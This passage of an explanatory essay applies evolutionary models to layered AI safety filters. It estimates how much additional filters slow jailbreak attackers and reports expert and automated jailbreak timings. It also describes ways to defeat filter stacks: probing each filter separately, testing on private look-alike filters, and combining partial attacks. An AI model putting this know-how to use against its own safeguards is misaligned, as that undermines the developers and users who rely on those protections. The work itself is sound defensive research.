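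But attackers can't use partial solutions unless they recognise them. In the model, the modules' fitness contributions add up, so an individual with one very good module reproduces faster even if its other modules are poor. In a filter stack the results multiply, so an attempt that fails one filter fails completely. Without feedback from each filter, attackers who share failed attempts can't tell which parts are worth keeping.

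Attackers also have more control over exchange than the individuals in the model, which receive random modules and lose the ones they had. Attackers can choose which pieces to combine and keep the originals, which makes sharing more useful against any defence. The model may therefore exaggerate the difference between modular and integrated defences, because the modular population's early lead comes from avoiding the damage of random exchange.

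The later crossing is harder to apply to attackers, because they need only an attack that works, not the best possible one. If attacks assembled from separate pieces can get past the whole stack, the lower maximum for modular solutions doesn't protect the defender. If they always fall short, attackers who search for pieces will stall, and those who look for an attack that works as a whole may eventually do better. The model provides no way to convert *t* = 182 into attempts or hours. In the influenza application, where one unit of time is a year, the crossing would come after nearly two centuries, although the virus moves to a new cluster every few years.

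Park and colleagues compared modular and non-modular sequences of the same length, so their result is about how a defence of a given size is arranged. It does not measure how much an additional filter would slow an attacker.

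## Why more filters may slow attackers instead

Supporters of defence in depth expect each additional filter to slow attackers down. They claim that a harmful request will get past all the layers much less often than past any one of them, even if no single layer is reliable.

Defence in depth comes from older safety-critical industries. Dung and Mai give the example of nuclear power, where operators rely on well-run plants but also on surveillance and emergency plans in case something goes wrong. They report that Google DeepMind appeals to the idea in its plans against misuse of AI, and that OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles.

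### Multiplying the miss rates

Dung and Mai compare a single safeguard that fails 1 percent of the time with ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the ten fail independently, they all fail together only once in ten billion cases, so ten mediocre safeguards can be far safer than one good one. But if the ten always fail in the same cases, the whole set still fails 10 percent of the time, ten times as often as the single safeguard.

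For two filters, an exact formula covers everything between these extremes. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of harmful items that each filter misses, and let ρ be their failure correlation, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the filters always miss the same items. The joint miss rate, the share of harmful items that gets past both, is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1−*p*₁) *p*₂(1−*p*₂)).

The first term is the figure developers get by multiplying the miss rates, and the second corrects for shared misses. The equation follows from the definition of a correlation, so it holds for any two filters and any set of test items.

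If each filter misses 10 percent, the formula reduces to 0.01 + 0.09ρ. The table's last column shows the average number of tries an attacker would need if each try were a new item drawn at random from the same set.

| ρ | Joint miss rate | Average tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 53 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 18 |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 11 |
| 1 | 10% | 10 |

An attacker would need ten tries on average to get past one filter. A second filter raises that number whenever the correlation between the two filters' misses (ρ) is below 1, but the benefit shrinks quickly as the correlation rises. At ρ = 0.5, an item that has passed one filter has a 55 percent chance of passing the other, compared with 10 percent if the misses were unrelated.

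ρ can't reach 1 when the filters' miss rates differ. With miss rates of 10 percent and 1 percent, its highest possible value is about 0.30. At that value, the weaker filter misses everything the stronger one misses, so a correlation that looks low can mean complete overlap. With three or more filters, the correlations between pairs no longer determine the joint miss rate, so developers have to count the items that get past every filter.

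The formula also shows why a weaker filter can be the better addition. Suppose a developer has a filter that misses 10 percent and can add one of two others. One misses 5 percent, but its failure correlation with the existing filter is 0.5. The other misses 20 percent, but its misses are unrelated to those of the existing filter. The joint miss rate is 3.8 percent with the more accurate filter and 2 percent with the less accurate one. Dung and Mai similarly recommend that researchers often prioritize techniques that fail in different conditions over techniques that fail less often.

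Shared failures are also Dung and Mai's main reservation about defence in depth. They compared seven techniques for training or designing safe AI systems and asked which of seven general problems could defeat each one. Three inexpensive techniques shared almost all their weaknesses: training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, and having a weaker system supervise a stronger one. All three rely on the same standard way of training models. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it doesn't cover input or output filters. It does show that safeguards with different names can have a common weakness, so the correlation between real filters' failures has to be measured.

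### The cost of complexity

Miss rates describe a fixed set of items, but attackers change their attacks. In 2000, the biologist H. Allen Orr found that organisms adapt more slowly when selection acts on more of their traits, and called this the "cost of complexity". Like the multiplication argument, this result suggests that adding filters may slow attackers.

Orr used a model that the statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher published in 1930. Fisher pictured an organism as a point in a space with *n* dimensions, one for each trait. One point in this space is the optimum, and fitness falls with distance from it. A mutation moves the organism a fixed distance *r* in a random direction, so it nearly always changes every trait a little. The mutation is beneficial if it moves the organism closer to the optimum.

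*Fisher's geometric model and the cost of complexity* (2021), a set of notes from a reading group at Ghent University, goes through the calculation. If the organism is at distance *z* from the optimum and *n* is at least about ten, the chance that a mutation is beneficial is close to

1 − Φ(*x*), where *x* = *r*√*n* / 2*z*,

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take a mutation a fifth as long as the distance to the optimum. With ten traits, about 38 percent of such mutations are beneficial. With 100 traits the share is 16 percent, and with 1,000 traits it is less than 0.1 percent. There are simply many more ways to make something worse when many things have to be right.

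Orr added two further effects. In a complex organism, helpful mutations bring it less far towards the optimum. They also give it a smaller advantage, so they are more likely to disappear by chance before they spread through the population. Together, these effects make the rate of adaptation fall at least as fast as 1/*n*. For the mutation in the example, going from ten traits to 100 makes adaptation about 39 times slower.

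For an attacker, the traits would be the properties of an attack that affect whether it passes. A new filter that responds to new properties adds dimensions, so a random edit is less likely to improve the attack overall. A filter that responds to the same properties as an existing one adds few or no dimensions.

Some of the model's assumptions fit attackers poorly. Each mutation spreads or disappears before the next one arises, so individuals have nothing to exchange. The model has only one optimum, but many attacks may get past the same stack of filters. Mutations are random, while attackers choose their edits. Fitness also rises smoothly as the organism approaches the optimum, as if an attacker learned after every edit whether the attack had come closer to succeeding.

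### How much modularity saves

Modularity ought to reduce this cost, for the reasons Wagner and Altenberg gave. Welch and Waxman (2003), in *Modularity and the Cost of Complexity*, tested this by letting each mutation affect only some of the traits. They concluded that such changes to the model reduce the cost only to a limited extent. According to a reader's notes on the full paper, *Welch JJ & Waxman D 2003 Modularity and the cost of complexity* (2012), a minimum cost proportional to 1/*n* always remains, and modularity can even slow adaptation under some conditions.

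A calculation with Fisher's model shows where the remaining slowdown comes from. The table again uses a mutation a fifth as long as the distance to the optimum. It compares Fisher's case with the most modular case possible, in which every mutation changes exactly one trait, and gives the speed of adaptation relative to an organism with ten traits in Fisher's case.

| Effect of each mutation | 10 traits | 100 traits |
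|---|---|---|
| Changes all traits | 100 | 2.6 |
| Changes one trait, and only one trait is badly adapted | 138 | 13.8 |
| Changes one trait, and all traits are equally badly adapted | 80 | 0 |

In the table, as in the results Lorenz and colleagues reported, modularity helps only when a single trait is badly adapted. The benefit is larger in the complex organism, but adaptation is still ten times slower with 100 traits than with ten, because only one mutation in 100, rather than one in ten, changes the trait that needs it. The zero in the last row arises because each of the 100 traits is only slightly off its best value. Smaller mutations would still help, but one of this size leaves the trait equally far off on the other side.

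This is consistent with the simulations in which modular populations adapted faster, because those populations exchanged modules and Fisher's model has no exchange. Biologists also don't consider the model realistic. Zhang (2023), in *Patterns and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy*, calls it a toy model and reports that most genes affect few of the traits researchers have measured. Limited pleiotropy therefore describes organisms better than Fisher's assumption that every mutation affects every trait.

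If an attacker repairs an old jailbreak by editing at random, every additional requirement slows the repair, even when edits for one filter never affect another. In this case, the slowdown comes entirely from not knowing which part of the attack to change. If only one part in 100 needs changing, an attacker who knows which one avoids the roughly 99 in 100 random edits that would fall on parts that already work.

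### When only the worst trait counts

In Fisher's model, a very good trait can partly make up for a bad one. A filter stack doesn't allow this, because an attack that easily passes two filters and narrowly fails a third is still blocked. Labourel, Bansept and McCandlish (2026), in *Weakest link epistasis and the geometry of genetic load*, analysed a model closer to this situation. Each trait has a score between 0 and 1, and the organism's fitness is the lowest of these scores. They compare it to a barrel with staves of unequal length, which holds water only up to the shortest stave. A chain of enzymes can behave similarly, since improving one enzyme hardly increases the output if another is slowing the chain down.

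If an organism has three traits that score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the lowest score determines its fitness, then its fitness is 0.2. A mutation that raises the second or third score leaves fitness unchanged, so selection doesn't favour it. A mutation that raises the lowest score from 0.2 to 0.8 increases fitness only to 0.5, because the trait that scores 0.5 is now the lowest. If each mutation affects a single trait, only one mutation in three can be beneficial.

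Selection in this model also doesn't preserve progress on traits other than the worst one. If the third trait drops from 0.9 to 0.3, fitness is still 0.2, so selection does nothing to prevent the loss. The loss limits fitness only later, once the worst trait has improved. Saved copies protect an attacker from such losses only if the attacker can tell which copies contain something worth saving.

If a pleiotropic mutation affects *k* of *n* traits chosen at random, the chance that it affects the worst one is *k*/*n*. As *k* rises, more mutations can help, but more of them also push some other trait below the current minimum, which makes the organism worse off. Labourel and colleagues don't conclude that one arrangement adapts faster than the other.

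In fact, their main result is that the arrangement makes no difference in the long run. They calculated the genetic load, which is how far average fitness remains below its maximum once mutation, selection and chance have reached a balance. In the simplest case the load is

*n* / (*n* + *N*),

where *N* is the population size. With 1,000 individuals, it is about 1 percent for ten traits and 9 percent for 100. A version of Fisher's model has the same load, and neither pleiotropy nor modularity alters it. This supports the view that adding requirements makes a problem harder however its parts are arranged. It is an equilibrium result, however, and gives no estimate of the time needed to get there. Part of the load also comes from harmful mutations that spread by chance, which is not a problem for an attacker who can go back to an earlier version.

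A filter stack is a stricter case of the same rule. If every filter returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a block, the product of the results equals the lowest result. In the biological model, the organism benefits when its worst trait improves from 0.2 to 0.3. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attack worked sees no sign of progress, even after fixing two of three failures.

Without per-filter feedback, it doesn't matter how neatly the attack divides into pieces. In the earlier example with three filters, adding a fourth would raise the search from a billion tries to a trillion, whereas it adds only 1,000 tries with full feedback and no interference. The disagreement between the two views of modular defences is therefore more about what attackers can find out than about the mathematics.

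### Modules that stop improving

Even when every improvement brings an immediate benefit, a population may not be able to improve all its modules at once. Venkataram, Monasky and colleagues showed this with the bacterium *Escherichia coli* in *Evolutionary stalling and a limit on the power of natural selection* (2020). They damaged its translation machinery, the roughly 200 genes the cell uses to make proteins, by replacing one of its proteins with a version from another bacterium or a reconstructed ancestral version. The mildest replacements had little effect on fitness, while the most severe reduced it by about 35 percent. They then let 60 populations evolve for 1,000 generations and sequenced 36 of them at regular intervals.

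In the badly damaged populations, mutations that repaired translation spread early. After about one such mutation per population, these repairs nearly stopped, although other parts of the cell kept improving. Of 27 translation mutations that the researchers tracked, 14 took over their population and 13 lost to competing lineages. In at least two cases, the winning lineage carried improvements to other modules instead.

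Venkataram and colleagues call this evolutionary stalling, when a module stops improving although better versions are available. They couldn't directly observe that translation could still improve, but they had several reasons to think so. In three populations, for example, a second translation mutation had begun to spread before a competitor displaced it. Thirteen of the 20 most severely damaged populations were still less fit than the control strain at the end of the experiment, by about 0.5 percent on average.

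Stalling happens when beneficial mutations are common and recombination is rare, so lineages with different improvements compete instead of combining them. According to Venkataram and colleagues, recombination should reduce stalling if each module's genes lie close together.

Something similar could happen among attackers who copy whichever attack works best. If one attack gets past the input filter particularly well, others may adopt it and abandon a less impressive attack that contained the solution to the output filter. This would hurt attackers more than it hurt the bacteria, because an attack with one stalled piece fails completely, whereas a stalled module slightly reduced the bacteria's fitness. But attackers can avoid this by keeping records and combining pieces from different attacks, which the bacteria in the experiment couldn't do. The experiment compared modules within the same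 cell, so it provides no evidence that organisms with more modules adapt more slowly overall.

Stalling may not last, either. In *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms*, Kim, Ardell and Kryazhimskiy (2026) modelled a population with two traits, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ measure how far each trait is from its optimum. Each distance lowers fitness by (*x*/*a*)², so a smaller *a* means stronger selection on that trait. They compared a pleiotropic version, in which nearly every mutation changes both traits, with a modular version, in which each mutation changes only one.

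In the pleiotropic version, the trait under stronger selection improves faster throughout, and the other falls further and further behind in relative terms. In the modular version, the two shortfalls settle into a fixed ratio,

*x*₂/*x*₁ = *a*₂²/*a*₁²,

which Kim and colleagues call module-selection balance. In their simulations *a*₁ was 1 and *a*₂ was ½, so the more strongly selected trait should end up with a quarter of the other's shortfall. At this ratio, a mutation in either module brings the same benefit. If one module gets ahead, its remaining mutations become rarer and less useful, and selection shifts to the module that has fallen behind. Stalling is therefore a temporary phase on the way to the balance. Recombination makes the approach slower, because each module can then improve more independently of the other.

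Kim and colleagues checked this against an experiment in which *E. coli* has evolved for 60,000 generations in constant conditions. If many modules stall at first and improve together later, beneficial mutations should be concentrated in a few genes at first and then spread over more of them. In data from six populations, the effective number of genes with new mutations rose from about 55 to about 85 in the first 17,500 generations and then stayed roughly level. This fits the model, but the evidence is indirect because the data cover mutations, not how well each module worked.

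The model doesn't compare speed fairly. When mutations are rare, the shortfalls shrink exponentially in the pleiotropic version but eventually only in proportion to 1/*t* in the modular one, where *t* is time. But helpful mutations run short in the modular version as its traits improve, whereas about half of all mutations in the pleiotropic version remain helpful until the population is close to the optimum. This difference in supply, rather than modularity itself, may be why the modular version finishes more slowly.

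When an attack must pass a stack of filters as a whole, module-selection balance both helps and hurts the defender. An attacker who works on all the pieces of the attack has to wait for the slowest one, so a strong additional filter can still delay success. But the balance also means that no piece is permanently neglected, since an attacker who can see the progress of each piece will tend to move on to whichever one is holding the attack back.

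### How attackers might get the missing feedback

The argument that more filters slow attackers is strongest when attackers can't see which filter stopped them. Those who think separate filters are easier to beat can reply that attackers may be able to find out. Attackers could use clues that services already give, or learn how one filter behaves by sending requests that only it is likely to block. They could also pay for a service that returns more detailed error codes, or test attacks on a similar filter that they run privately. Testing on a similar filter helps only to the extent that it makes the same decisions as the real one.

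Low failure correlation doesn't prevent this. The dials of Simon's defective safe are completely independent, yet the thief still opens it quickly. A developer could measure a failure correlation of zero and still greatly overestimate how much work an attacker must do when they get feedback on each filter.

Even noisy feedback helps the attacker. Suppose that in the example with three filters, the attacker has to send every variant 50 times to find out which filter blocked it. If edits for one filter don't disturb the others, the search takes about 150,000 tries instead of 3,000. That is still more than 6,000 times faster than searching without feedback.

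Hiding some of the information helps the defender more than making it noisy. If the attacker can't tell a block by the input filter from a refusal by the model, but can tell when the output filter blocks something, the first two obstacles behave like a single one that lets through 1 variant in a million. The search then takes about 1,001,000 tries. About a million go to the first two obstacles, whose miss rates still multiply because the attacker can't tell them apart, and the output filter adds only 1,000.

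## What changes when the defender can redesign the filters

The calculations so far hold the filters fixed while the attacker searches. The combination of Simon's safe and the PIN of a Wi-Fi router stay the same between guesses. But a company that runs a language model can change its filters at any time, including to prepare for a particular attack it expects. A critic of the comparison with evolution can therefore argue that the biological results describe a different problem, in which a population adapts to conditions that nobody controls.

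### How a developer can disrupt the search

The thief in Simon's example could adjust each dial separately, heard a click when a dial was set correctly, and kept that setting while working on the others. A developer can interfere with each of these three advantages.

Merging filters makes it harder for an attacker to adjust to each one separately. If a developer replaces an input filter and an output filter with an exchange classifier, the attacker faces one verdict instead of two.

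The service could return the same message whichever filter blocked a request, so that attackers couldn't tell which filters they had passed. In the earlier example with three filters, this raises the search from about 3,000 tries to a billion. But honest customers would lose the detailed codes too.

When the company replaces a filter, an attacker loses the progress made against it. The attacker can go back to a saved version of an attack, but that version passed a filter the company no longer uses.

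Banning accounts forces an attacker to keep opening new ones. If a company closes an account after 20 blocked requests, an attacker who needs 3,000 tries has to open about 150 accounts, while one who needs a billion has to open 50 million. Bans therefore work best when the company also withholds feedback, which raises the number of tries needed. Bans alone don't erase the attacker's progress, because the search can continue from the next account.

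The most drastic step is to withhold a model from the public until its filters are ready. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers use and how they test them. Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models for this reason. In a passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei writes that the company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

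Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that this delay was mainly meant to give the company time to secure its model weights and improve alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions. Only the pause in releases directly concerns the filters.

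Waiting gives the company's staff and invited testers time to search for weaknesses before anyone else can, but it doesn't make a filter harder to pass. A host usually can't delay a virus in this way. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that capabilities should advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. But attackers can practise on older models in the meantime. They may also find a similar model elsewhere because, according to Amodei, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

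### Separate filters are quicker to replace

Wagner and Altenberg's argument about organisms applies to the developer too. A company that wants to block more requests about biological weapons doesn't want to make its model worse at programming. It runs less risk of that if it can retrain one filter and leave everything else alone.

A modular defence may therefore be easier to break but also quicker to repair. Suppose that attackers need *A* days to find a working attack after each patch, and the developer needs *P* days to notice the attack and patch the filter. Attackers then have a working attack for this share of the time:

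*P* / (*A* + *P*)

If a modular defence falls in three days and takes one day to patch, attackers can get through 25 percent of the time. If an integrated defence holds for ten days but takes five days to patch, they can get through 33 percent of the time. Patching the integrated defence in two days would cut that to 17 percent. These numbers are invented, but in general, modularity reduces the share of time a defence is open if it speeds up repairs by a larger factor than it speeds up attacks.

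This measure suits harms that stop when the attack stops, such as a stream of fraudulent messages. It works poorly for biological weapons, because someone who has obtained usable instructions still has them after the defender patches the filter. For such harms, the time until the first successful attack matters more, so a defence that takes longer to break is better, even if repairs also take longer.

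A defender can also repair filters faster than testers can check the repairs. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safety system several times after the AI Security Institute (AISI) found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most harmful questions in a domain. AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

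### Immune systems and attackers who plan

Organisms also adapt to defences that change in response to them. The human body makes a huge variety of immune cells before it meets any particular virus. When a virus arrives, the cells that recognise it multiply. Some of them also mutate their antibody genes, and those whose antibodies bind best multiply most. Influenza faces this changing defence and still spreads every winter.

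Farmers and doctors also design defences deliberately when they combine crop toxins or drugs. But a developer, unlike an immune system, can pay people to attack the defence before real attackers do, and can change its layout, for example by merging two stages into one.

Attackers can also plan, either by keeping a working jailbreak secret so that the developer doesn't patch it or by building attacks around features the developer is unlikely to change. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's testing, Davies describes attackers and defenders as evolving together, with attacks growing more sophisticated as defences improve.

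Secrecy, however, also makes it harder for attackers to combine their partial solutions. In Park and colleagues' model, modularity sped up adaptation only when individuals exchanged modules. Attackers can make such exchange possible by publishing partial solutions, but the developer can read them too and patch the filters they defeat. Redesign therefore weakens the exchange that made modularity useful in that model. This effect is much smaller if a closed group shares partial solutions privately, or if one person runs many AI agents that pass results to each other.

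### When successive goals share sub-goals

Evolutionary simulations suggest that the effect of changing a problem depends on how much the new problem has in common with the old one. Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007) reported that populations can evolve faster when their goal keeps changing than when it stays the same. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, summarise those simulations and explain the speedup with a simpler model.

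Some of the simulations evolved logic circuits. One goal was to compute

(*x* XOR *y*) AND (*w* XOR *z*),

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The other goal had OR in place of AND. Every 20 generations, the simulation switched from one goal to the other. The circuits that evolved had three modules, one for each XOR and one for the final AND or OR, so the population only had to rewire the last module after each switch. Circuits that evolved under a single goal were usually more compact (ten gates instead of 11 in the published example), but they had no separate parts.

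Populations with switching goals also needed fewer generations to reach a perfect solution from random starting genomes. Kashtan and colleagues define the speed-up as the time needed with a fixed goal divided by the time needed with switching goals. It grew roughly as the 0.7th power of the fixed-goal time, so harder goals gained more. A goal that takes ten times as long as another when fixed takes only about twice as long when the goals switch.

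The speedup depended on the goals having sub-goals in common. When the goals changed at random and shared no sub-goals, populations usually failed to build on what they had already evolved, and evolution rarely sped up.

The 2009 model replaces the circuit with a table of numbers, **A**, that turns an input **v** into an output **Av**. The goal is to produce a certain output **u**. Fitness is

*F* = *F*₀ − |**Av** − **u**|² − *ε* Σ *a*ᵢⱼ²

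The second term penalises wrong outputs. The last term applies a small penalty for every number in the table, much as making proteins uses up a cell's resources. The population climbs this landscape, faster where the slope is steeper.

In the simplest case, the table has two rows and two columns. The first goal is to turn the input (1, 1) into the output (1, 1). For the top row, this requires *a*₁₁ + *a*₁₂ = 1, which gives a line of solutions. The point on it with the smallest sum of squares is (½, ½), where each output depends on both inputs. The second goal is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1), which requires *a*₁₁ − *a*₁₂ = 1. The two lines cross only at (1, 0), the modular solution, where the first output depends only on the first input.

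With just the first goal, the population quickly reaches the line and then moves slowly along it towards the lowest-cost point, because only the small cost *ε* pulls it that way. If *ε* is 0.01, the remaining distance along the line shrinks to about a third in 50 units of time. If the goals alternate quickly, each pulls the population towards its own line, and the distance to the crossing point shrinks by the same proportion in about half a unit, which is 100 times faster. Only one goal is active at a time, but the population's position still reflects the previous one.

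A conflicting change would not help. If the second goal were to turn (1, 1) into (−1, −1), the two lines would be parallel, and the population would move back and forth between them without reaching a solution to both.

This simple model is less relevant to attackers than the circuit simulations are. With a single goal, the population reaches the line of correct solutions in a fraction of a unit of time, and only the search for the most efficient one is slow. An attacker needs only an attack that works, and would stop on reaching the line. In the circuit simulations, the speed-up applied to finding any perfect solution.

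### Patching one filter at a time

A developer who patches one filter changes one of the attacker's sub-goals and leaves the others unchanged, much as the simulations replaced AND with OR. If the attack divides into pieces, the attacker has to repair only one of them.

The invented stack of three filters shows how much this helps. As before, *q* is the chance that an edit made to pass one filter causes the attack to fail another that it had passed. Suppose an attacker has a working attack when the developer replaces one filter or all three, and that old pieces of the attack are useless against new filters. If the developer replaces one filter, the attacker has to pass the new one while still passing the other two. This takes 1,000/(1−*q*)² tries, as many as the third filter took in the original search.

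| *q* | One filter replaced | All three replaced, feedback from each | All three replaced, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 3,000 | about 1 billion |
| 0.5 | 4,000 | 7,000 | about 1 billion |
| 0.9 | 100,000 | 111,000 | about 1 billion |

If attackers get feedback from each filter, a single patch is an efficient defense. An attacker needs at least a third as many tries to recover from it as from a replacement of the whole stack, and about nine-tenths as many when edits often interfere with each other. With this feedback, the developer should also spread patches out. At *q* = 0.5, the attacker needs 12,000 tries to recover from three patches if each is made after the attacker has recovered from the last, compared with 7,000 if all three are made at once.

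If the developer hides which filter blocked an attempt, spreading patches out is a mistake. When only one filter has changed, the rest of the attack already works, so if the whole attack succeeds, the attacker knows the new piece is right. Patching one filter at a time therefore gives the attacker the feedback that the developer had tried to hide. Not knowing which filter changed would only make the search about three times as long. If the developer replaces all three filters together, before the attacker has solved any of them, the attacker needs about a billion tries.

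That figure assumes the new filters have little in common with the old ones. A new model's release is the most natural time for such a change, but developers also reuse filters from earlier models, so attackers may still find some familiar sub-goals.

The simulation results don't imply that patching filters helps attackers. The simulations alternated between two goals, each returning every 40 generations, so a population could find a structure that suited both. A developer, however, has no reason to bring back a filter that attackers have beaten. The changing goals also made populations evolve faster, whereas an attacker who already has a working attack gains nothing from a patch.

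The simulations may be more informative about the kind of attack that patching favours. When the goal stayed constant, even populations that started with a modular solution soon lost it, because non-modular solutions are far more common and usually slightly better. By analogy, attackers have a reason to keep the pieces of their attacks separate only if they expect the defence to change. Steady patching could thus encourage the modular attacks that make a modular defence easier to beat. People who regularly switch between several companies' models come closest to the simulations, because they keep returning to the same few sets of filters.

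### Frequent and large changes

Park and colleagues studied changes that don't recur. In their model, every *T* units of time, the environment changes and redraws each interaction strength at random with probability *p*. On average, this removes a share *p* of the fitness that the population has gained. The population then climbs until the next change, and eventually its gains and losses balance:

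*f*(*t* − *T*) = (1 − *p*) *f*(*t*)

Here *f*(*t*) is the fitness a population starting from random sequences would have gained by time *t*. Each change sends the population back to an earlier point on this curve.

Park and colleagues compared populations with three levels of modularity, *M* = 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The most modular population was the fittest when changes came often. As the interval between changes grew, the population with *M* = 0.8 overtook it, and the one with *M* = 0.6 did best at the longest intervals. Larger changes extended the lead of the more modular populations. The effect depended roughly on the size of the changes divided by the interval between them, *p*/*T*, so changes half as large but twice as frequent had about the same effect.

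Under the short-time formula, if the environment redraws 90 percent of the interactions every half unit of time, a fully modular population ends each period with about 40 percent more fitness than a fully non-modular one. Shortening the interval to a quarter of a unit roughly halves the fitness the modular population reaches. Frequent redesign should therefore hold all attackers back, but give those with modular attacks a larger lead over the rest.

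This is compatible with the finding that unrelated changes rarely speed up evolution, because the two studies made different comparisons. Kashtan and colleagues compared changing goals with constant ones, while Park and colleagues compared modular with non-modular populations under the same changes.

The model leaves out two things a developer can do. First, a developer can patch the weakness that attackers are using, whereas the model's changes are random. A small patch can make every known attack fail, even if it hardly alters the filter's other decisions. Second, a developer can merge filters, which changes the positions of the interactions. The model redraws only their strength, so *M* stays the same, which resembles retraining each filter on new data. Merging filters is the largest difference between deliberate redesign and the model.

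### Side effects that start to matter

*q* may also change when the defence does. In *Fitness variation across subtle environmental perturbations reveals local modularity and global pleiotropy*, Kinsler, Geiler-Samerotte and Petrov (2020) studied 292 yeast mutants that had adapted to a shortage of glucose. They measured each mutant's fitness in 45 environments by giving it a DNA barcode and tracking the barcodes as the mutants competed with their ancestor. Some environments differed only slightly from the original one, for example in the amount of glucose or the shape of the flask. Others contained drugs or a lot of salt.

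Close to the original conditions, a few abstract traits were enough to predict the mutants' fitness. Kinsler and colleagues inferred these traits from fitness across environments, without measuring anything inside the cells. In very different environments, some traits that had hardly mattered became important, so mutants that had been almost equivalent could differ widely in fitness. Kinsler and colleagues call the mutations "locally modular" but "globally pleiotropic". The mutations had side effects all along, but these made little difference to fitness where the yeast had evolved.

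Two common types of mutant, with changes in the genes *IRA1* and *PDE2*, grew better than their ancestor when glucose was scarce but much worse in very salty conditions. Kinsler and colleagues point out that such a reversal doesn't prove a mutation has hidden side effects, because the same trait could help in one environment and harm in another. Their evidence for such effects comes from comparing many mutants across many environments.

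For attacks, this suggests that a low *q* applies only to the filters that someone has tested. An edit to an attack that seems to affect only the input filter may also change the model's internal activity. This makes no difference until the developer adds a classifier that monitors internal activity, when pieces of the attack that used to work together may stop doing so. Making an existing filter stricter would be more like a small change in glucose, so adding a new kind of filter could hurt attackers more.

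In the yeast results, side effects could help as well as harm in a new environment, and mutants that looked alike in the original environment responded differently to the same change. Similarly, an attacker with a large and varied collection of old jailbreaks has a better chance that one of them still works against the new filter, even if they all seemed to work equally well against the old one.

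### How long experts need

AISI's tests provide some evidence of how much developers can slow attackers in practice. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading AI systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the later system. Davies gives the times as ten minutes and seven hours.

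According to Davies, this improvement came from developers' effort and investment in safeguards, such as separate classifiers or additional training, and not from the models' growing abilities. Scores on capability tests explained only about 10 percent of the differences in resistance to jailbreaks. Testers needed about five hours to jailbreak one model in biology, which its developer had defended heavily, but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harmful request. This comparison is particularly useful because it holds the model constant.

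The later figures come from cybersecurity:

| System | Domain | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two systems, 2024–2025 | Biology | About 10 minutes |
| Later system, released six months afterwards | Biology | About 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | Hours, for some of the jailbreaks |

The last row comes from a summary of OpenAI's system card by the security vendor Penligent. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before the release. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and took measures against them, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. One would expect this if each patch left most of the attacker's problem unchanged, but Penligent doesn't report whether later attacks reused pieces of earlier ones.

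The table can't show whether progress stopped after 2025, because the systems, domains and tasks differ. It also doesn't separate the effect of more filters from that of better ones. Real attackers would probably need longer than the testers, because the testers don't risk losing their accounts and, for GPT-5.6, could see the classifiers' labels. Expert hours may soon be the wrong unit for measuring attackers' effort, though, because in February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

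Even seven hours is short compared with the time a developer needs to discover an attack, retrain a filter and check that it doesn't block too many harmless requests. If this work took only one day and attackers needed seven hours to recover from each patch, they would have a working attack 77 percent of the time. If they needed only ten minutes, they would have one 99 percent of the time. The developer would need filters that hold for more than nine days to bring this below 10 percent with one-day repairs.

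## Whether tests of single filters predict the whole defence

Developers often test their safety filters one at a time, so they need to estimate the strength of the whole stack from those results. Supporters of defence in depth multiply the filters' miss rates, while those who think separate filters are easy to beat expect attackers to succeed much more often than this calculation predicts. Two studies from 2026 compared such predictions with measurements. One covered jailbreaks of a chatbot, and the other covered the actions of AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks.

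### Seven safeguards around an older model

For *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023 that is fairly easy to jailbreak. They wanted a weak model because they needed the safeguards to fail sometimes to see whether they fail together. They then repeated the tests on Llama-2-7b-chat, a model from the same year that refuses far more readily.

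Five of the safeguards can block a prompt. One is a guard model that classifies both prompts and answers. Two check the text, one for improbable wording and one for unusual fragments. Two are probes that read Vicuna's internal activity at an early and a middle layer. The other two change how Vicuna answers. One adds an instruction that encourages Vicuna to refuse, and the other runs Vicuna on several slightly altered copies of the prompt and goes with the majority.

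The attacker was a genetic algorithm that evolved a population of prompts over 30 generations with full information about the safeguard it faced. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran it three times against each safeguard on 100 harmful requests. They also counted how many of 100 harmless prompts went unanswered.

| Safeguard | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
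| Instruction to refuse | 75% | 39% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 15% |
| Unusual-fragment filter | 74% | 8% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 26% |
| Improbable-wording filter | 72% | 8% |
| Altered copies | 65% | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 26% |

Only the guard model made a large difference. Altered copies helped a little, and the results for the other five safeguards were within the margin of error of using none.

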